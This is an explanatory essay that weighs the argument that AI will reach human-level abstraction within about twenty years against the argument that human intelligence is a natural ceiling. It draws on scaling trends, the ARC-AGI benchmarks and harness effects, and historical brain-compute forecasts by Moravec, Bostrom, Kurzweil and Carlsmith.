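# Will AI Reach Human-Level Abstraction Within Decades, and Is Human Intelligence a Natural Ceiling?

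## The two arguments and their premises

Two arguments about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go use the human mind as a reference point. The extrapolation argument starts from the steady growth of AI over the past decade or so and concludes that machines will match human abstraction within about twenty years. The ceiling argument holds that natural selection raised our ancestors' intelligence and then stopped raising it, so human minds mark an upper limit that machines will not pass either.

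Abstraction means finding the general rule or concept behind a few cases and applying it to cases that look different. A child who has seen a terrier and a greyhound and then recognises a poodle as a dog is abstracting, though with help from adults, who supplied the word and the category. Concept formation means making a concept that nobody has supplied, as physicists once did with energy. A machine might apply human concepts very well and still be poor at making its own.

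### How developers train and scale a model

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The model acquires its skills through training instead of having them written by hand. During training, the network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an immense number of examples.

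*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text during this stage. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or, in mathematics and programming, software may check the answers automatically. Many recent models also compute for longer when used and write out intermediate steps before they answer.

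Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and compute. Developers invest in scaling because its effects have been unusually regular. Bengio and colleagues report that ten times more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this pattern has held while models grew a millionfold. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, but they are observed regularities that may not hold beyond the range already tried. They also predict technical scores, which can rise without a matching rise in usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4.5 although its gains fitted the scaling laws.

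### What "human level" can mean

Claims that a machine has reached human level depend on which humans it is compared with and on which tasks, and authors differ on both. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at human level across most cognitive tasks, and grades systems from 0 to 100% on ten equally weighted abilities. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the median human instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale based on skilled adults, in which a "competent" system reaches their 50th percentile, an "expert" system their 90th, and a "virtuoso" system their 99th. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for systems at the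 99th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

"Median adult" and "median skilled adult" are very different standards, despite their similar names. The median lawyer would pass an exam in contract law that the median adult would fail. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the "competent" step of the ladder, which obscures this difference.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Because an organised group can do more than any of its members, they require the system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because the standard would otherwise rise as better tools made people more capable.

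A mathematics competition shows how a system can pass one of these tests and fail another. FrontierMath is a set of 300 problems that run from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that Fields medalists find hard. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 such problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and OpenAI's model o4-mini solved slightly more, 22%. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, and the model solved none that every team had missed.

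Neither comparison is quite fair. Pooling gives the humans eight attempts at each problem to the model's one, while the average penalises teams that had no specialist in the relevant field. Epoch AI estimated that the proper human score for the contest was between 20 and 30%. Newer models have far surpassed this 2025 result, but it is still unclear which humans to compare them with.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that good performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually picks the tasks. This problem is worse for AI because its abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. By the time a system reached the median adult on its weakest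 task, it would be far above the median on many others.

### The extrapolation argument

The argument from past growth to human-level machines needs four premises.

1. A measure of AI capability, or of the inputs to it, has grown steadily.
2. The measure tracks general ability, abstraction included.
3. The growth will last long enough.
4. Human level lies within the distance that the growth will cover.

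The evidence for steady growth is strongest for inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for algorithms that get more from each operation, by multiplying three trends. Each year, better hardware increases compute per dollar by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. All three factors are uncertain, so the product is more uncertain still. Published estimates differ even for training compute alone, with Genewein and colleagues estimating growth of about four times a year and Bengio and colleagues estimating five.

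However, effective compute is an input, while the conclusion is about an ability, so the second premise has to connect them. Genewein and colleagues lay out two possibilities. If new capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially. If each further step takes several times more compute than the last, the same exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. They do not think anyone can yet say which it will be. Measuring capability directly with tests avoids this problem but raises another, since scores may rise because a system has become better at tasks of that kind, without any improvement in abstraction.

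The third premise is a stronger assumption than it may appear. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by a factor of ten billion in ten years and 10<sup>20</sup> in twenty. Forecasters are uncertain even about much shorter periods. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), working with Bengio and colleagues, drew up four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a complete stall to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and judged all four plausible.

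A reliable growth rate can predict when AI will reach human level only if we also know how far AI has to go. That distance depends on whether AI is compared with the median adult, the best individual or a large research organisation, so a forecast for one does not apply to the others.

### The ceiling argument

The argument from evolution to an upper limit also has four premises.

1. Selection favoured greater intelligence in our ancestors.
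2. Selection has stopped raising it.
3. It stopped because more intelligence was unattainable, rather than because more did not pay or time was short.
4. Whatever stopped it would stop machines too.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a halt alone is weak evidence of its cause. The speed of airliners climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, and the OECD uses this as a model of how technical progress can stall. Military jets and Concorde flew faster, but faster flight cost more than most passengers would pay. It would have been a mistake to infer a physical limit on flight from airliner speeds in 1970, and the third premise may rest on the same mistake about brains. A larger or busier brain also has drawbacks, and selection stops adding to an organ when the addition would lose more offspring than it gains, whether or not a better organ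 could exist. If evolution has lacked the time to go further, brains have not reached a limit.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay in *Philosophy Now*, James Miles (2024) defends a ceiling of this sort. He argues that natural selection cannot produce minds above ours, because culture took over from genes once people had shared concepts, and selection then stopped acting on intelligence. If he is right, intelligence stopped rising because selection no longer rewarded it, not because a smarter mind was impossible. His reasoning therefore supports the second premise of the ceiling argument and undercuts the third. It does not apply to minds that engineers build, since engineers do not need selection to reward the result.

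Miles's wording is sometimes broader than his reasoning. He writes that intellects much higher than ours "cannot exist in this universe", which, read literally, would also rule out machines. Elsewhere he limits the claim to what the universe can reach "naturally". When he turns to AI, he worries that AGI, "should we one day get there", would lack compassion, but he sets no upper bound on its intelligence. The essay is best read as a claim about evolved minds, and those who cite it against superintelligence need a separate argument that the limit applies to machines.

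It is also unclear whose intelligence forms the ceiling. Miles expects intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of about 100, like us. Paul Buckingham, a reader, replied in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that human intelligence varies too much for "our" level to have a clear meaning. Miles has a partial defence, because selection could hold a population's average steady while individuals vary around it. That defence does not apply to machines. Half of humanity is already at or above the median, and developers who could build a machine equal to the best individual would have no reason to stop at the average. For machines, the ceiling must therefore be at least the level of the best individual. Machines under that ceiling could still accomplish a great deal, because developers can copy a program. Shah and colleagues note that automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale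 and speed could produce results beyond anything that people accomplish.

### Three limits under one name

People who talk about a ceiling on intelligence may mean any of three limits, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest kind of ceiling is a limit on evolved brains. A brain has to run on the energy in food, grow from an embryo and, in our species, pass through the birth canal. If constraints like these stopped evolution from producing greater intelligence, they would limit a machine only where they also applied to it, and few of them apply to a data centre.

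Genewein and colleagues describe a mathematical limit on intelligence that would apply to any mind, including machines and aliens. They measure intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent named AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approach that score from below. Intelligence defined this way therefore has a maximum, but this doesn't show that humans are anywhere near it.

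François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles that test abstraction in machines, places human intelligence near the ceiling. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet treats intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding, and compares improving it further to making an already round ball rounder. Towell replies that the ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested.

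In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch makes a different case for a limit on any mind. He argues that a brain, like a computer, can run any program given enough time and memory, so minds' hardware can differ only in speed and memory, which people can add to themselves with technology. He concludes that no concept is permanently beyond human understanding and that AGIs and humans have the same range. This claim is about kinds of thought, so one can accept it and still expect machines to think a million times faster than an unaided person. Patel doubted that people could expand their own speed and memory so easily.

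The remaining limit, the abstraction barrier, concerns one method of building machines. Current models learn largely from what people have written, drawn and recorded. The hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones, and so may stall near human level. If it holds, it would produce the plateau that the ceiling argument predicts, but the cause would be the training method, which is not part of that argument, rather than evolution. A machine that learned in some other way might therefore avoid the limit.

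### Why the conclusions are independent

The extrapolation argument is about when AI will reach human-level abstraction, and the ceiling argument is about the maximum level of intelligence AI can reach, so neither conclusion settles the other. In the table, "human level" means the performance of the best individual human across most cognitive tasks.

| | Human level is the upper limit | Machines can go well beyond human level |
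|---|---|---|
| **Machines reach human level within about twenty years** | A quick rise, then a plateau | A quick rise that continues past the best individuals |
| **Machines need much longer** | A slow rise towards the same plateau | A late arrival, then further growth |

Nothing in the table is contradictory, and researchers answer the two questions separately. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, but they allow that reaching human level may take longer than a few years. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at human level, but say they are highly uncertain about when powerful systems will arrive. Events could also decide one question and leave the other open. If twenty years pass without a human-level machine, the forecast fails, but a ceiling remains possible.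 A machine that equaled the best individuals next year would fulfill the forecast without ruling out a ceiling, which would remain possible until some machine clearly surpassed them.

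## What abstraction is and how machines are tested for it

The extrapolation argument depends on the assumption that AI systems get better at abstraction as their test scores rise. To check this, researchers need a definition of abstraction and a test that is hard to pass without abstraction. They disagree about the definition, and a system can often do well on a test without using abstraction.

### Chollet, Mitchell and LeCun on abstraction

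Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests built on that idea. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, at least as efficiently. By Chollet's definition, a chess program that beats grandmasters after millions of practice games could be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after an afternoon. Abstraction makes fast learning possible by letting a learner extract a rule from a few examples instead of thousands.

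Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers concepts central to understanding. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports her view that concepts are mental models of categories, situations and events, which let people infer causes and predict the results of actions. People can also apply a concept to a new setting by analogy. For example, someone who knows why a bottle pours slowly can recognise a bottleneck in a factory or on a motorway. Mitchell judges understanding by whether a system reliably does the right thing in an unfamiliar situation.

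Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says in a conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*) that an abstract representation leaves out the details nobody can predict and keeps those that make prediction possible. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. A good representation can also make a puzzling observation easy to explain. Some planets occasionally seem to move backwards when seen from Earth, which is hard to explain if Earth stands still but easy if Earth also orbits the Sun and overtakes other planets.

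LeCun is developing an architecture called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) to learn such representations from data. One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a compact description, and another, the predictor, predicts the next description. Neither has to reproduce the original observation, so the encoder can leave out details that can't be predicted. But if the encoder gave every observation the same description, the predictor would always be right and the descriptions would be useless, so training has to push the encoder to keep as much information as it can.

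A machine can do well by one of these accounts and badly by another. A system that needed a million examples to learn a concept, but then applied it everywhere, would satisfy Mitchell's account but do badly by Chollet's. A network that forecasts turbulence from a simplified description of a fluid has an abstract representation in LeCun's sense, even if the network is useless for anything but fluids. The best-known tests are closer to Chollet's and Mitchell's accounts than to LeCun's. In these tests, the solver must find the rule behind an unfamiliar problem from a few examples.

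### Memory, search and borrowed concepts

Memory can produce a right answer without any abstraction. Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as solving a novel problem, which depend very little on prior knowledge, from crystallised abilities, such as vocabulary, which depend on it heavily. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces this distinction to Raymond Cattell in 1943. It is hard to apply to a language model, because a question that is new to the examiner may resemble thousands in the model's training data. Still, models can score very differently on tests of the two abilities. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes models that scored above 90% in many categories of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstraction puzzles that later models have mastered.

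Brute-force search is another substitute for abstraction. In the first public contest on Chollet's puzzles, in 2020, 913 teams competed and the winners solved about 20% of the private test. Their program tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as reflecting or recolouring a shape, until one fitted the examples. It found the right rule for the puzzles it solved, but it relied on people to choose the operations and on the computer's speed to test enough combinations.

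Even a perfect score on such puzzles would show nothing about concept formation, because the designers build them from concepts that people already have.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

A letter puzzle shows how a tester can tell whether someone is using a concept or a memory. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Nearly everyone answers ijkm, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Other rules fit the example just as well, such as "replace the last letter with e", which would give ijke, or "turn every d into an e", which would leave ijkl unchanged. People prefer the first rule because it describes a relation that can hold between any letters.

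A language model also answers ijkm, but perhaps only because it has so often seen m after l. Testers check this by changing the alphabet. In Science News's example, b and u swap places, so the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs r, s, t, b, v.

With b and u swapped, the opening pair becomes aucd and auce. For the string qrst, the answer is now qrsb, because b follows t in this alphabet. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer qrsu. The string ijkl wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the swap doesn't affect those letters and the answer is still ijkm. Only a problem that involves a displaced letter can test whether a solver is applying the concept of "next" or relying on a memorised sequence.

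Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol and Mitchell gave people and several GPT models problems of this kind, using the usual alphabet, a shuffled one, or symbols in place of letters. People did well on every version. As Science News reported in 2024, every GPT model did worse on the altered versions and usually failed them. This was good evidence that those models relied on the familiar order of the alphabet, but it is weak evidence about current models, which can write out the new alphabet and count along it before they answer. The ARC tests cover the same kind of question over a longer period and include results for the newest models.

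### The grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second cell by cell, with no list of answers to choose from. The rule might be that closed outlines fill with colour and open ones stay empty. The solver has to notice that filling depends on whether an outline is closed, not on its size, colour or position, and then find the closed outlines in a new grid that looks different.

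The designers let the puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects hold together and persist, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that patterns can be symmetrical. They leave out words, numerals and cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should not help.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules take several steps or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in the first set. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training to make sure that people could solve every one. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks means that each one can be solved by someone, not that a typical person gets them all right.

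For about five years, developers made little progress on the puzzles through their main method, which was to make language models far larger. Models that answer directly, without intermediate reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt to each problem. The leading technique in the foundation's 2024 contest was to retrain a network briefly on each puzzle's examples before it answered. This brought the best score on the private test to 53.5%. At about the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the breakthrough among general-purpose models.

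Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced the set in May 2025, when o3 scored 3.0%. The team that won that year's contest reached 24% with a small model it had trained on artificially generated puzzles. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%, and OpenAI itself reports 95.0% in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newest model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles, so scores on either set no longer separate the best models.

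Pre-training compute had little effect on these scores during the years when it grew fastest, and a forecast made in 2023 from the ARC record would have been far too pessimistic. Scores later rose steeply, partly because of how the foundation chooses its puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers pick problems that current systems fail, the first scores will be near zero whatever else those systems can do, and later gains will look steeper than progress in general.

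### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and a model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

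In one of the games, tu93, the player crosses a maze with guards and moving patrols. It has to discover by experiment how to get through the maze, then how fights with the guards work, and then how the patrols move, and combine all this on later levels. The designers ran random players through the games for up to a million steps to confirm that no one could get past the easy opening level by chance. To avoid repetition, they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

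The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, however long it takes. For each level, the foundation divides a human reference number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the reference is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model can score at most 115% on a level. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 6/15, or 40%, for that game. The total score is the average over all games.

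This formula penalises blind search, which was the best approach in a 2025 preview contest. Both leading entries searched for a win by trying as many different actions as they could. The winner, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

### What the human testers scored

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the participant solved. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and no second attempt, and typically spent about seven minutes on it. A game could enter the set only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Six or more people finished many of the games, but the claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" is consistent with eight out of ten people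 failing a given game.

The human reference for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the first-time players who completed it. To score 100%, a player must finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical finisher, and few individuals would. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The commentator Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because it was disputing its own model's poor result. But its estimate fits the scoring rules much better, since anyone who gives up halfway gets no credit for the later levels, which count most.

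The human baseline has changed since the launch. The foundation first compared models with the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the foundation's report uses the median finisher, which is easier to match. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, so the change made little difference to models with very low scores.

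### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

These are the leading official scores on the private games that the foundation reserves for testing commercial models. Every company's model is tested through nearly the same interface.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

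The rise was uneven. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both lower than the score of the older Opus 4.6. The record then rose in three quick jumps of about fifteenfold, fourfold and twofold. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto said that an extended trend line would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year.

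By one measure, GPT-6 Astra reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for Astra, 99.9%, under a different interface. With that interface and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after machines could finish the games, and now says it was wrong. It found that the best models tend either to miss a game's rules entirely or to find them and then play about as efficiently as a person.

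Astra's notes on the games show that it reduced the screen to a private shorthand of objects, positions and rules. In one game, it listed which coloured mechanisms to extend or retract, in what order and to what length. This turned a screen of 4,096 cells into a few numbers from which the model could work out what each move would do. That is close to what LeCun means by an abstract representation. But the games have deterministic rules, so they contain little of the noise that makes real video so hard to predict, which is the difficulty that concerns him most.

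### Why two interfaces give such different scores

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7% result, lets the model carry notes from one move to the next but discards its private reasoning after every action. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9% result, keeps the private reasoning available, and software condenses the history when it grows too long.

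OpenAI had shown in July why this might matter. Its engineers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game from scratch at every move, because it had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The test software also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

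The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison favors Sol because it was tested on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used to test Opus 5.

Astra's results show the same effect on the private games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model computes before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
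|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting hardly matters when Astra has continuous memory. Without it, Astra apparently has to compensate by reasoning more at every move, though more effort didn't always help, since it did worse with low effort than with none. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the Adapter with no reasoning effort beat Astra in the Standard harness at full effort by 34 points. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the two models played in different harnesses.

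But the headline exaggerates. With the same two kinds of help, Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's July experiment, which used easier games. In the Standard harness, where neither model had that help, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so much of the improvement must have come from the model.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since all of them play under nearly identical conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. For comparing models with people, the Adapter is arguably fairer, because people remember what they were just thinking without having to write it down. Chollet would exclude any harness that contains knowledge of the test, but The Decoder reported that he accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. ARC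 Prize now publishes both scores.

Evidence supports Chollet's line. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Its success on the first game relied on the designers' insight, which did not carry over to the second.

The foundation also took the 97.1% as proof that models can read the screen well enough and fail for other reasons. A more recent paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), argues instead that perception limits scores more than planning does. Its agent, SARBLOH, scored 59.4% on the public games, and 63.5% when given a prepared briefing and map. Each score comes from a single run, so a four-point gain is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Anyone can also tune a system to the public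 games, so the foundation excludes scores on them from its official ranking.

### Targeted training, cost and shortcuts

High scores might reflect training aimed at the tests. ARC puzzles are easy to check and therefore easy to mass-produce. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that this has happened with the first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation's main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when reasoning about one puzzle, used the numbers that stand for colours in ARC files, although the testers had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

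ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for because its private games differ in their mechanics from the public ones, but preparation may still help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two rivals and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning reads this as a sign that Opus 5 was trained on similar games. ARC Prize credits better reasoning and points out that the model wrote equations for reflections, which no earlier model had done. Both may be right, since practice on similar games could teach a model useful habits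 of reasoning that don't carry over to every new game.

Cost matters too, especially under Chollet's definition. Efficiency could include data, time, computation and risk, but the foundation chose to count only actions. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra learns these games in fewer actions than people do, but at about 27 times the cost. The action count also leaves out everything the model learned in training, although human players bring years of experience as well.

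A system can also reach the right answer through the wrong rule. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles grouped by concept, such as inside and outside. They asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. On text versions of the puzzles, some models matched human accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and relied more on surface patterns. On image versions, accuracy fell sharply, but models sometimes described the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images. The models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

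Defenders of the scores can answer that each test designed to block such explanations has been beaten faster than the last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if the Adapter score counts, though it has not quite been beaten on the Standard harness. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so less than six months is unusually fast.

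Speed alone cannot settle the matter, because developers may also have become faster at preparing for tests. They also had more warning, since the foundation had shown three sample games in July 2025, eight months before the launch. The way Astra won is stronger evidence for the defenders. Memorised answers could not have helped it with games it had never seen, and blind search would have used far more moves than people need. It must have worked out the rules of most games from little experience, which is abstraction by Chollet's definition and, within this kind of game, by Mitchell's.

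The second premise of the extrapolation argument is that the measure tracks general ability. ARC-AGI-3 scores are not enough to support this, because they track how well a system finds rules in small, closed worlds where every action has a fixed result and people have built the rules from familiar concepts. ARC Prize cites these limits as its reason for not calling Astra an AGI, and is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

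## Predicted dates: brain-sized computers, expert surveys and their record

Long before there were benchmarks to extrapolate, people were predicting when human-level machines would arrive. The oldest method is to estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, then use the rate at which computers are improving to project when they will match it. Later forecasters added the cost of training, and survey organisations ask researchers what they expect. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to show where some of the reasoning went wrong.

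### From neurons to a date

In *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970), the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", which would surpass any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1993, give or take ten years. He reasoned from the number of neurons in the brain and from when electronic components would become cheap and fast enough.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, one of the best understood pieces of nervous tissue. The retina turns each image into about a million signals that mark edges and movement, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. Moravec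 took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He scaled by volume, but by his own counts the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, about 100 billion compared with 100 million. Scaling by neurons would have given 10<sup>12</sup>, a hundredth of his figure. As a check he used Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which by his reckoning had a thirtieth of a brain's power. The check works only if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and Moravec's only reason for choosing that fraction was that it seemed plausible.

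In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and estimated an upper one by counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each, which gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The lower figure applies if programmers can replace a cluster of a thousand neurons with one efficient routine, and the upper one if the computer must imitate every neuron separately. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

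In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that capacity by about 2020 and machines to reach human level in 2029.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating this. He relied most on estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently and nobody is sure how much computation the retina performs. He found estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, and put the chance that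 more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a machine that worked differently from a brain might need less.

### What the uncertainty is worth in years

Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, a factor of 10,000. If computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to get from the bottom of the range to the top is

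years = log(10,000) / log(*g*).

The table applies this to Bostrom's two doubling times and to two current growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

| Growth rate | Years to cross the range |
|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every 18 months | 20 |
| Computing power doubles every 12 months | 13 |
| Compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year | 23 |
| Training compute grows 4 times a year | 7 |

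The growth in supercomputer speed fits the slower of Bostrom's rates. IBM was due to deliver a supercomputer capable of 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second in 2000, and by 2020 Japan's Fugaku could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Two forecasters who disagreed only about how much computing power is needed to match the brain could therefore have picked dates almost twenty years apart. If the true requirement were 10<sup>21</sup>, reaching it would take another twenty years at the same rate. Training compute has grown faster, mainly because developers spend more each year, and the range of dates shrinks to seven years only if their spending keeps growing.

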